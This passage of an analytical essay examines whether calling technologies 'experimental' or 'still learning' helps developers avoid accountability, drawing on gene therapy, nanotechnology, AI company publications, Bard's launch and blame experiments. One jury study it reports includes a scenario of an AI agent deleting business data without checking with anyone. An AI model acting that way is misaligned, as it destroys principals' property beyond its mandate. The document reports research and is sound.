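This was accountability by Bovens's definition, because outside bodies demanded explanations, judged them and imposed consequences. But the government's case was about false statements made to volunteers and in grant applications, progress reports, and submissions to the FDA and ethics committees. None of the sanctions were for the overselling that the 1995 panel had criticised. This fits Audétat's broader observation in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (2022) that people seldom have to answer for promises they fail to deliver, unless they have misled patients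 or committed fraud. His example of fraud is the blood-testing company Theranos, whose managers went to prison.

The death also led to new rules. From March 2000 the FDA required sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit their plans for monitoring safety (HHS, 2000). Coghill reported that the agency also sent 156 letters about 276 trial applications to check how sponsors were running their studies. In May Raub (2000), a US health department official, told the Senate that investigators would have to ask volunteers to reconfirm their consent after a death or serious illness that might affect their willingness to continue.

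Investigators also found that researchers across the field had reported harm poorly. Distillations says that 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years, and that researchers had reported only 39 of these cases promptly, as the rules required. Raub told senators that researchers had failed to report to NIH, but that the FDA had received its reports on time. The difference matters because NIH discussed gene therapy in public, while the FDA treated much of what it received as confidential.

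NIH's expert committee on gene transfer lost its power to approve trials in 1997, and researchers could enrol volunteers before the committee had discussed the risks. NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), written by a working group after Gelsinger's death, recommended that nobody enter a novel trial until the committee had finished that discussion, and that companies not be allowed to treat serious adverse events as trade secrets. The Scientist reported that the Institute of Medicine later advised, when researchers knew more about the dangers, that most gene therapy trials no longer needed the extra review and that the committee should turn to newer technologies. Here a technology's novelty was a reason for more scrutiny, which is the opposite of a protected space.

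In the 2005 announcement of the penalties, the acting head of the FDA still said that gene therapy had "tremendous potential to benefit patients". The death hadn't proved that gene therapy would never work, and later research supported his view. James Wilson turned to a different family of viruses that provoke weaker immune reactions, and in 2019 the FDA approved a treatment based on one of them for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills infants. But this success doesn't excuse what the researchers failed to tell volunteers in 1999.

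### Testing the biotechnology revolution

Regulators oversee individual trials, but for a long time hardly anyone checked the larger claim that biotechnology was transforming medicine. Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin checked it in *The Myth of the Biotech Revolution* (2004). Consultants, companies and governments had said that biotechnology would make drug discovery much more productive. Nightingale and Martin compared research spending with measures that such groups used themselves, including patents and newly approved drugs.

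A 2004 study found that biotechnology's output had not kept pace with spending. It concluded that the technology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier technologies had, and that policymakers who had planned for a revolution should reconsider. Promoters could reply that a new drug takes more than ten years to develop, so 2004 was too early to judge. That is a reasonable defence of the technology but a weaker defence of the promise, since speed was a large part of what they had promised. The study also shows that a broad promise can sometimes be tested if someone chooses measures and a date, although it had no power to make anyone respond to the results.

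### Nanotechnology and voluntary rules

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre, gave governments an opportunity to assign responsibility before a disaster. According to *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004), the name covered existing work in physics, chemistry and other fields, and by 2004 risks had played only a minor part in what people expected of it. Promoters spoke of tiny machines and of connecting brains to computers. Audétat writes that these stories made many scientists and European officials uneasy, but that the European Union funded the field anyway to stay competitive.

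In February 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. Its accountability principle went much further than the rules for gene therapy by making researchers and their organisations answerable for the social, environmental and health effects of their work on present and future generations. In a 2009 column for Nature Nanotechnology, the physicist Richard Jones questioned whether this asked too much of scientists. A chemist who makes a new particle has little control over which companies later use it or for what, and may be unable to foresee the result.

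The principle was also too weak to achieve its stated aim. The code was voluntary, and it set up no body that could question researchers about long-term harm or penalize them. Future generations can't question people who are working now. The principle used the word "accountability" for what could, in practice, only be a forward-looking responsibility. A narrower rule, such as requiring laboratories to publish their safety data, would have promised less but given others something to enforce.

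Britain and the United States tried to collect data on engineered nanomaterials through voluntary reporting. The British environment department ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received 13 submissions, 11 from industry and two from universities.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started a similar programme in January 2008. By December 2008, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials. In its interim report of January 2009, the EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market had not been reported. Only four companies had agreed to produce new test data, the more demanding part of the programme. The agency concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

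Companies may have had innocent reasons not to report, such as worries about trade secrets, the cost of compiling the data or doubt about what counted as a nanomaterial, so a missing report isn't evidence that a product was dangerous. But the voluntary schemes were meant to identify risks while the technology was still developing, and regulators didn't receive most of the information they had asked for. France made reporting compulsory from 2013 and received thousands of declarations in the first year. That total isn't directly comparable with the British figure, because distributors had to declare as well as manufacturers, but the gap is so large that this probably doesn't explain all of it. The US government introduced a mandatory reporting rule in 2017. This record is a reason to be cautious about voluntary commitments by AI companies, at least when a commitment costs money and nobody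 can penalise a company for ignoring it.

### Medical trials and AI releases

Medical regulation limits how many people an experimental product can reach. Before a drug trial starts in the United States, the FDA must review its design, an ethics committee must approve it, and volunteers must give consent after hearing about the known risks. A drug normally has to pass larger trials before doctors can prescribe it widely. Raub counted about 400 gene transfer trials between 1989 and 2000, with just over 4,000 patients in total, and only 1 per cent of the trials had reached the final phase of testing. In contrast, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", and millions of people were using it within weeks. An AI company can call a product experimental without limiting how many people are exposed to its faults.

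With AI, consent also covers fewer of the people at risk. A volunteer who signs a trial consent form is usually the one who bears the risk, but someone who accepts a chatbot's disclaimer may pass its errors on to people who never saw the disclaimer. For example, waiters whose employer follows advice about tips from New York's chatbot have not agreed to test the chatbot.

Software, however, is much easier to correct. A gene therapy can't be washed out of the body as many conventional drugs can, Distillations notes, whereas a developer can change an online model for all its users within hours or switch it off. It is therefore reasonable to release some software with faults that would be unacceptable in a medicine, and full licensing would be excessive for a program that drafts party invitations. But an update doesn't undo earlier harm, and a developer can't recall a model that people have already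 downloaded. If an organisation can suspend a faulty system with little expense or disruption, it also needs a good reason to leave it running.

The stopping rule is probably the most useful practice for AI developers to borrow. The researchers in the Pennsylvania trial had written down beforehand which results would stop it, so the FDA could say that it should have stopped. New York's chatbot had no such rule. Without waiting for a licensing system, a developer or deployer could set a limit on serious errors before release and publish it so that outsiders can check whether they kept to it.

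The Gelsinger case also shows that a review can achieve little if the reviewers rely on the people they are reviewing for information. The ethics committee read that everyone was well. An outside assessor who sees only the failures an AI company chooses to report is in a similar position, and the nanomaterial schemes suggest that many companies won't report much unless they have to. Independent access to incident records would help with both problems, although AI companies would need to protect users' privacy, as hospitals do with patients.

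The penalties are harder to apply to AI. The US government could bring its case because the researchers had taken public money and had made statements to regulators and ethics committees that it could compare with the clinical records. A company that funds its own AI model and has no duty to report safety results might release a harmful system without making a false statement to a regulator. Investigators would then have to look for another duty the company had broken, starting with what it had told its users.

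## What company documents, interviews and incident records show

Researchers have studied what AI companies publish about safety on their websites, observed AI projects, interviewed the people who work on them and examined records of failures. Most of this research shows only that developmental framing is common. It takes more evidence to show that people use it to deflect blame, and more still to show that they succeed and someone avoids having to explain or pay.

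### What companies publish

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 texts from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, companies they chose because many people use their chatbots. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results from each, excluding duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. The collection, completed by July 2025, had 38 updates (mostly blog posts about policies and safety measures), 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages.

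The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a method for examining how a text's language supports the power of whoever wrote it. Two of them drew up a list of labels for passages, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Each tested the labels separately on sample documents, and they revised the list twice before one of them labeled the whole collection. The researchers also looked for what the companies had left out.

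De and colleagues use Bovens's definition of accountability, and they found little of it in what three companies wrote. The companies discussed forward-looking responsibility at length and gave nearly everyone a share of it. OpenAI promised to test its models before release, Google told users what they may not do with its AI and worried that they might trust it too much, and all three companies gave governments a part to play. But they seldom made clear who would face consequences once a model had harmed someone.

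Several parties can reasonably share responsibility for an AI failure. Someone who uses a chatbot to run a scam, for example, is surely more to blame than the developer. But unless somebody has decided beforehand which party must answer for what, each can blame another after a failure.

Google came closest to settling who pays when AI fails. It advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules for AI, which might "place unfair blame", and to change the general rules only after thorough research had shown that existing contract, tort (civil wrongs such as negligence) and other laws had failed. De and colleagues treat this advice as an attempt to limit outside control. It would also leave payment to whoever is liable under existing law, although an injured user might need a lawyer to find out who that is.

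The companies also described safety as work that nobody can finish before release. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Google called AI an "early-stage technology" that could have unforeseen consequences, and Anthropic described its approach as "still evolving". De and colleagues argue that the companies gave themselves leeway for failures by stressing how unpredictable AI is.

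These statements are probably true, and they are central to the case for iterative deployment. But OpenAI's remark about the limits of laboratory testing would be just as true if the company had tested its model for only a week, so readers can't use it to judge whether six months was enough. Anthropic compared AI testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. In those industries an outside regulator decides whether a plant may open or an aircraft may carry passengers, so the comparison supports outside licensing at least as much as it supports trust in careful companies.

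The study covers only three companies, and its sample depended on how a search engine ranked their pages. The search terms also favoured pages about aims and values, but terms of service and court filings are more likely to state who bears a loss. De and colleagues are openly critical of corporate influence, and a more sympathetic reader might have coded some passages as candour. They acknowledge that their reading is interpretive and suggest experiments on how audiences respond to such language. The study is good evidence that these companies use developmental framing, but it can't show why they do or whether any injured user received less because of it.

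### Claims in research papers

Promises about AI also appear in research papers that engineers later turn into products. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) is about "social claims", statements in machine learning research that a new method will benefit society or can do some useful job. Researchers usually support these claims with scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's performance. But a high score on a set of photographs doesn't show that a face recognition system will work well for the police.

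Kou and colleagues cite a 2014 paper that described face recognition as "closely approaching human-level performance". Robert Williams was later wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. They do not show that the police relied on that paper or its model, and they leave tracing links between claims and harm to future work. The example does show how much a benchmark result can differ from what happens to a suspect.

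They define a "dead zone of accountability" as a part of the machine learning world that resists scrutiny, whether because of its methods, its habits or who holds power in it. They think social claims fall into one. Many people assume that a scientist's job is to produce general methods and that whoever builds a product is responsible for the consequences. Later researchers can then cite the earlier claim to gain authority and funding, even if the promised benefit never arrived.

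Kou and colleagues want researchers to defend the benefits they choose to advertise. This is less than the nanotechnology code asked for, so it is less open to the objection Richard Jones raised about that code, that a scientist can't foresee or control what others will do with a discovery. A researcher who has no evidence that a diagnostic model will help patients could leave that claim out. One long-running conference on applications of AI already asks for deployed systems with measurable benefits, so it is possible to meet the demand, at least in applied work.

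Kou and colleagues build partly on *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that many deployed AI systems fail at the basic task they are meant to do. Debates about AI ethics often assume that a system works and ask whether its use is fair. Even critics can repeat promoters' claims if they warn that a system works dangerously well when it hardly works at all. If Raji and colleagues are right, calling a product "still improving" can mislead, because it suggests that the product already does its main job and only needs polishing.

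Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so failures from that period are a poor guide to what they can do now. But a tool that uses a capable model can still fail at its job, as one did recently in Finland.

### Inside AI projects

*Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) describes a generative AI tool at a Finnish public organisation. The tool was meant to help claims specialists, who handle welfare benefits, find what they needed in a large body of scattered, constantly changing guidance (University of Eastern Finland, *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*). The researchers followed the project for nearly a year and a half. The team continued with it throughout, although the tool did not become accurate, precise or consistent enough to do what they had promised.

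Choroszewicz and Rannisto counted nine justifications for continuing. Five were about the tool: that it would save time, save money, make work easier for staff and treat citizens more fairly, and that people wanted it. The other four were about the value of working quickly, boldly and experimentally. People who reasoned this way expected failures and aimed to learn from them. Because the model was opaque, the team struggled to explain why it had failed, and so to decide what result would justify stopping. Many hoped that newer language models from outside would solve the problem, but Choroszewicz and Rannisto report that this expectation "proved wrong several times".

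As the promised improvements were delayed, the team paid less attention to the tool's output and more to the people using it. The team considered whether the claims specialists needed training or better prompts (the instructions a user types in), whether the documents were in the wrong format, and whether the organisation was ready for AI. Criticism moved from the tool to its users, and the investment continued. Of all the fieldwork on AI projects, this comes closest to showing that developmental framing succeeds.

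Some of that criticism may have been fair, because a tool that searches documents depends on the documents it is given. The team could have checked by having its own experts question the tool using well-prepared files. If it still gave wrong answers, more training for the claims specialists would not have helped much. The project might also have continued without the nine justifications, because of general excitement about AI or money already spent. Neither account of the study describes a citizen who lost a benefit because of the tool. Both are about whether an organisation held its own project team to account, which is easier than getting redress for a member of the public.

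Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues spent 18 months with an international humanitarian organisation that was building an online map for use in emergencies (*Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, 2020). The team's 2017 funding application had promised that AI would automate time-consuming tasks. A staff member recalled that mentioning AI gave the project credibility, no matter which feature the team had in mind.

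The team first planned a chatbot that would use machine learning to gather information from people in the field. The developers found this too fragile and used a simple text search instead, which one of them said wasn't really AI but was meant to look "a bit smart". The aid workers then asked them to drop it, because someone would have had to sift through everything it collected. Next, a consulting firm built an "Analyze" button to find useful records from past missions, but when staff tried it for the Philippines, it returned information about Rwanda.

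The developers called this a temporary setback and said the results would improve as the database grew. Meanwhile, the team had to present the map to potential sponsors inside the organisation. They stopped demonstrating the button and instead showed a slide with what Claude called "the results that we would have wanted". The staff feared that a bad demonstration would distract from the rest of the map, which worked.

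This is unusually direct evidence of intent, because it comes from someone on the team. The team was trying to protect the project from harsh judgement. It was not escaping blame for an injury, because the map had not yet launched and the button had harmed nobody. Dandurand and colleagues don't report whether the audience understood that the results on the slide were only hoped for. If it did, the slide simply stated the team's goals, as presentations often do.

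The team gave up on the button despite the excuse about more data, and finished the map without it. Fixing the button would have cost money that nobody had budgeted, and the consulting firm owned the code. Dandurand and colleagues, who had by then joined the project as partners, had also advised the team to start with what the aid workers needed, which might not be AI. The researchers admit that their advice contributed to the decision, so the case can't show how such a project would end without them. It does suggest that a limited budget and an outsider asking awkward questions can make it harder to defend a tool by saying it will improve.

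Plesner and Meier, in *Leaders extend hope when AI projects fail to deliver on promises*, are more sympathetic to managers in this position. They teach at Copenhagen Business School and have studied Danish organisations experimenting with AI. They write that managers often renegotiate the promise when sponsors ask for results. Some repeat it with a later date, and others promise something new or point to results nobody had asked for. A manager may also broaden the meaning of AI until the project's output counts as AI. Managers do not necessarily take responsibility for saying which parts of the original promise they have kept.

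Plesner and Meier argue that this is legitimate leadership, not evasion, because it keeps people working through difficulties and creates new commitments. That seems right when a manager sets a new date, since the sponsor can ask again on that date. It is less convincing when a manager redefines AI. Deciding that a plain text search counts as AI after seeing the result changes the test. Their article doesn't give the number of organisations or interviews, so it shows that managers do these things but not how often.

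### Private doubts and public promises

Managers who hold out hope of improvement may believe what they say. *Beyond the hype* (De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people in the field privately thought by interviewing 30 people who worked on or with AI and robots in health care. Eighteen were scientists, four were clinicians, and eight came from companies or non-profit care organisations. The interviews took place between February and August 2020, well before ChatGPT was released.

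Most interviewees were wary of the hype, and some of them benefited from it. A scientist who studied robots for social care said the excitement was often a "marketing gimmick", but admitted that it was the reason for much of the funding. Younger researchers applying for grants felt they had to show promise, and feared that money would dry up if the technology disappointed. Senior scientists with secure posts were freer to express doubts.

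This partly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which the people who produce a technology are less sure of it than those who promote it. But in health care AI the same person often did both. They could be cautious in an anonymous interview with a sociologist and more hopeful in a grant application.

De Togni and colleagues go further and argue that ambiguity about AI served to "immunise" the interviewees' work against critique. This is their interpretation of how people talked, and none of those quoted admits to being vague on purpose. They may have been vague because the term itself is vague. One professor with more than 30 years in the field said that asking for a definition of AI was "asking for the moon".

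The researchers did not interview patients or carers, so they can't tell whether patients are more forgiving when they hear that a technology is at an early stage. One surgeon mentioned a patient's son who assumed that a robotic operation must be better than the standard one. Such high expectations might make a family less forgiving if something went wrong.

### Why Google called Bard an experiment

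Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023 and called it an "experiment". The best evidence about why it did so comes from a Bloomberg investigation, which Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The reporters drew on accounts from 18 current and former Google workers and on internal documents.

Alarmed by the launch of ChatGPT, Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" by December 2022 and become more willing to take risks. According to employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive the shortcomings of new products if the company called them "experiments". If that is accurate, Google's leaders valued the label before Bard's release because they thought it might reduce blame.

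Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told staff the same month that they might have to compromise to release products faster. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness. Child safety still required 100 per cent, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, meaning the reduction of bias. So the company had a much more precise idea of "good enough" than the word "experiment" conveys. If it had published those thresholds, outsiders could have asked whether Bard met them.

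Google then asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could have caused serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people saw the message. People familiar with the matter said that Gennai overruled her own team's assessment that Bard could cause harm and wasn't ready.

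Gennai gave a different account, saying the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved what she called "a limited experimental launch", with disclaimers and stronger safeguards. Some staff thought the checks had been sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Others wanted the public to have new technology early because feedback would improve it faster. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority.

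This evidence of intent is second-hand, since employees were describing what their leaders had thought. The label was also accurate in that Google was still changing Bard, and the company had a real reason to warn people. Leaders could also hope for forgiveness without planning to refuse compensation to someone who gets hurt.

The label's omission is more troubling. A user who read the word "experiment" could guess that Bard would make mistakes, but not that Google's staff had already received dangerous advice from it about flying and diving. The consent form in the Gelsinger trial had a similar omission on a far more serious matter. Bloomberg's report came out within weeks of the launch and doesn't measure whether the public forgave Bard, so it isn't evidence that the label worked.

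### What happens after an incident

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined what happens after AI systems fail. They used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, mostly from the news, about harm or near-harm involving AI. When they downloaded it in March 2025, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The database's founders were inspired by aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer.

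Since 2023 the database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response. By their definition, a response is an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system, and it must at least acknowledge the incident directly. The editors had tagged 163 reports, spread over 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of these did not meet the definition, which leaves five that did. (In one place their paper gives the total as 64 instead of 163, but only 163 agrees with the percentage and with the number of tagged reports.)

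Much of the 97 per cent reflects how the editors used the tag, which they had applied to the reactions of victims, parents and legislators, and to comments that companies gave to journalists who contacted them. The figure is therefore not the share of companies that dodged their responsibilities. The small number of proper responses is more informative, but it may be too low, because the database depends on what newspapers report, almost entirely in English, and on what a few volunteers submit. A company that quietly apologised to a customer or paid compensation might never appear in it.

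In many of the comments to journalists, companies blamed somebody else. When Sports Illustrated was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said a supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. After an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, the developer said customers could adjust it. Neither company needed to claim that its technology was at an early stage. Describing a technology as unfinished or improving is only one way to avoid answering for a failure, and these records don't show that it is the most common.

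The few official responses promised improvement. In 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, apparently because the company had overcorrected for bias. Google acknowledged the inaccuracies and said it was working to fix them. Another company issued its first "Field Incident Report" after its security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues judge that the organisations that responded said they would learn but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

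Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft took it offline, and Peter Lee, a corporate vice president, responded with a blog post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company had run studies with users until it was comfortable with how Tay behaved, and had then wanted to learn from more people. He called Twitter "the logical place for us to engage with a massive group of users".

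Richards and colleagues object to the word "logical". Most people would agree that a developer learns by gradually widening the circle of users, but that doesn't make a massive audience on Twitter the next step after a set of user studies. Microsoft could have invited a few thousand people first, or kept the bot's messages private while staff read them. Lee presents a disputed choice about scale as an ordinary part of learning, and asks readers to accept Microsoft's terms for the experiment. The post did give some reasons for the decision, which is a first step toward accountability, but on Richards and colleagues' reading it didn't clearly state what would change.

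Whether Lee's language about learning spared Microsoft any consequences can't be established from the record. Richards and colleagues also found that no regulation applied to Tay, so Microsoft might have faced no penalty whatever Lee had written.

### The law and the victim

Other incidents suggest that the law matters a great deal. Richards and colleagues looked at seven incidents with tagged responses in which users were harmed and the same organisation had developed and deployed the system. In three of them, the authorities held the organisation to account, including under existing trade and data laws. In most of the other four, the company did little more than acknowledge the problem or temporarily switch off a feature.

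A company's response also seems to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended ordinary users, but when a later incident harmed an organisation, it launched an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues suggest that an organisation is better placed than individual users to insist on a serious response. They call the evidence tentative, and two incidents that also differed in other ways are a weak basis for a general conclusion.

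Incidents in the database were less likely to have tagged responses when the system's developer and deployer were known to be the same. Such incidents made up about 45 per cent of the total but only 33 per cent of those with responses. Incidents in which both were unknown made up 9.4 per cent of the total and 29 per cent of those with responses. Most of these involved deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings). After fake nude pictures of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and legislators took up the issue. These reactions came from people demanding accountability, so they don't show that anonymous developers were more willing to provide it.

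Richards and colleagues found no response from the large technology company when another business had deployed its language model. The same difficulty arose with New York's MyCity chatbot, whose developers and deployer overlapped. A company that sells a model may not need to call it experimental if the public directs its questions to the business named on the website.

Lawsuits can lead an organisation to change how it uses a technology even while it defends that technology. Police in Detroit tightened their rules for facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit, but kept stressing its benefits. Those promises of benefit may have helped them keep the system, although the database can't show whether they would have kept it anyway.

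An early-stage label can also count against a company. When a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, one writer asked in a report why Tesla could provide a system that "it admits is a beta", treating the label as a reason to blame the manufacturer and not the driver. Another reader might have thought that a driver who chose to use a beta should have been more careful. News reports can't show which reaction is more common, because the severity of the harm, the law and the victim vary between incidents along with the label. To isolate the label's effect, researchers need to show people the same failure and change only the description of the system.

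## Whether people blame a system less when told it is still learning

No known experiment has compared how people react to the same AI failure with and without a label such as "beta", "experimental" or "research preview". Google's leaders reportedly expected the public to forgive an "experiment", but nobody seems to have tested this. Psychologists and marketing researchers have run many experiments on related questions, mostly about whether people will use an algorithm that can learn.

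A label might change four reactions to a failure: how willing people are to use the system, how much they blame it, how much they blame the company, and how much compensation they think is due. If an airline loses someone's suitcase, they may keep flying with it because it has the only direct flight, but still expect it to pay for the suitcase. People decide whether to use a system partly by how they expect it to perform in the future, while they assign blame for a failure that has already happened. So even if a label affects use, it may not affect blame or compensation.

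### Learning and willingness to use

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it forecasts better than a person. Their participants also believed people are much better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. If that belief causes the aversion, people should be more willing to use an algorithm once they see it learn.

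Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 people recruited online. Participants imagined managing a call centre and forecast the number of calls on a given day, with help from an adviser described as either an "Industry Expert" or "Prediction Software". About two-thirds of them first saw the adviser's estimates over eight practice rounds, in which its errors either stayed at around 5 or 6 per cent or fell from 12 to 4.5 per cent. Everyone then made a ninth forecast, which determined their bonus.

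The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Participants who had watched the software improve gave its advice an average weight of 63.6 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent among those who had watched it make steady errors and 74.6 per cent among those who had not seen it at work. A weight of 60 per cent means that someone who first guessed 5,000 calls and was advised 6,000 settled on 5,600. The improving software had a slightly larger average error across the practice rounds than the steady software (6.3 per cent against 5.5), so greater overall accuracy can't explain why people relied on it more.

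These participants saw the improvement for themselves, which is much better evidence than a company's assurance that its product is still learning. They also risked only a small bonus, no one was injured, and there was no company to blame. Berger and colleagues suggest that developers publish regular comparisons with past performance, which would let users check the claim.

Other researchers have found similar effects on use. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) report seven preregistered studies in which they traced some of people's aversion to algorithms to a belief that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. They reduced that aversion by drawing attention to the algorithm's ability to learn. In *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 905 people in which the preference for humans over AI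 shrank when both improved, in tattoo design as well as in law, logistics and sales.

The closest test of a label is *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025). In its five studies, 1,167 participants did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake, and they used an algorithm more when it carried a "learning" label. Once the advice passed a certain level of accuracy, further improvement increased use of the labelled algorithm more than use of the unlabelled one. This suggests that the label adds to the effect of good performance and may do less for a poor system. A 2025 chatbot guide from Wharton, a US business school, already advises companies to use the label "Constantly Learning" to increase use.

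An algorithm labeled "learning" may be a finished product that gets better with data, but "beta" suggests that the developer hasn't finished testing, which could easily put people off.

### When people expect AI to help

A description can also change how people judge their own results. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), participants solved word puzzles. The researchers told them that an AI would help by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choosing puzzles of suitable difficulty. There was no AI, and the difficulty never changed.

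In the second of the two experiments, each person did 40 puzzles with the pretend AI and 40 without it. The 75 people in the final analysis expected to solve about 24 puzzles with the AI and 21 without (d = 0.32, a small to moderate effect), but they solved 61 per cent in both conditions. Even afterwards, they rated their performance higher when they thought the AI had helped (r = 0.45, a fairly large effect). In the first experiment, the webcam story didn't reliably raise expectations, but a simpler story about software that adjusted to people's errors did.

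Such expectations may be hard to undo with a warning. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, told some participants that an AI would make them worse at telling letters apart. Their expectations remained high despite this description, and a replication confirmed the result. A developer therefore can't assume that the word "beta" will make users cautious. Users who wrongly believe that a system is helping them may also be slower to complain about it, although neither experiment measured complaints.

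### Who gets the blame

The results of marketing research on failures differ from those of research on use. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told 403 people about an investment company, and half of them read that a mistake had lost customers money. People viewed the company more favourably when an algorithm had made the mistake than when a financial manager had (4.55 against 3.63). When there was no mistake, attitudes did not differ reliably between a company that relied on algorithms and one that relied on people.

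In another of their experiments, 157 people read about a retailer whose charity campaign had called Covid-19 a "Chinese virus", and could then donate some of their $1.50 payment through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. So people may be quicker to stop using an algorithm than a human adviser after a mistake, but more forgiving of a company when its algorithm is at fault than when its managers are.

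For companies that describe their AI as learning, the most important result is Srinivasan and Abi's finding that people responded more negatively to the company when the faulty algorithm used machine learning. They had predicted this, reasoning that an algorithm that learns seems more like it has a mind, and that people hold something with a mind more responsible for harm. If that is right, the word "learning" could attract users and still make the company look worse after a failure. However, the researchers measured attitudes and behaviour towards the company, which are related to blame but distinct from it. They also described how the algorithm worked and did not tell people that it was unfinished.

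Blame on an AI system can change without a similar change in blame on its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) compares people's judgements of a human, an AI system and its developer in different scenarios. Between two conditions, average blame on the AI differed by 19 points (49 against 68). Average blame on the developer differed by about 4 points (78 against 82), which could be due to chance. A label that made people more patient with a chatbot might likewise leave their opinion of the company unchanged.

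Research on disclaimers doesn't settle whether people blame a system less when told it is still learning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates experiments on AI errors and the cues that might alert users to them, including the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It sorts the outcomes into scepticism, verification and reliance, which show whether a warning helps people avoid a bad answer but not whom they blame if they act on one.

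### From blame to compensation

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined how blame placed on an AI system passes to the people and companies that can legally bear it. In the experiment, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI agent that destroyed business data. Each judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and its deployer. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One of these participants assigned the AI 65 per cent for deleting data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no reason to blame the company separately.

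The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first assigned 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The second time, this participant raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45 but lowered the deployer's to 30, even though the deployer had put the AI into use.

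In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, participants moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user. Many of them had scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After accounting for that, the shift remained in 26 of the 95 verdicts for which the researchers could make the calculation. Some of those 26 may reflect participants changing their minds for other reasons, because no comparison group answered twice without hearing about the AI's legal status. Still, trying to protect a company by directing blame at its AI may leave the victim with part of that blame.

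Small shifts in blame can have large effects on compensation. Suppose someone loses $100,000 and a jury finds them 1 per cent at fault. They can recover $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. A small share of fault can also be expensive for a company. If the victim of the same loss is 19 per cent at fault, the user 80 per cent and the deployer 1 per cent, joint and several liability lets the victim claim all of the remaining $81,000 from the deployer. We therefore can't tell from an experiment that measures only blame how much a label would cost the injured person, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary any label.

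### When a warning counts against the company

A label could also increase blame, because it shows that the company knew something might go wrong. Nguyen and colleagues taught participants to consider whether a party had taken reasonable care, whether the harm would have happened without its conduct, and whether it could have foreseen the harm. A company that warned of errors will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen them.

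The experiment also used a psychological model in which people blame someone more for accidental harm if that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Participants largely followed this pattern. When the model predicted more blame for one party than another, participants assigned that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons. Under this model, people would blame a company more if it knew about a fault and could switch the system off.

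But users also learn about the risk from the same warning, so people may blame them for not checking an answer they could easily have checked. Much depends on how specific the warning is. The label "beta" reveals little about what the company knew and gives users little help. A warning that "this chatbot often gets tax deadlines wrong" would be stronger evidence against the company and would give users a much better reason to look up the deadline.

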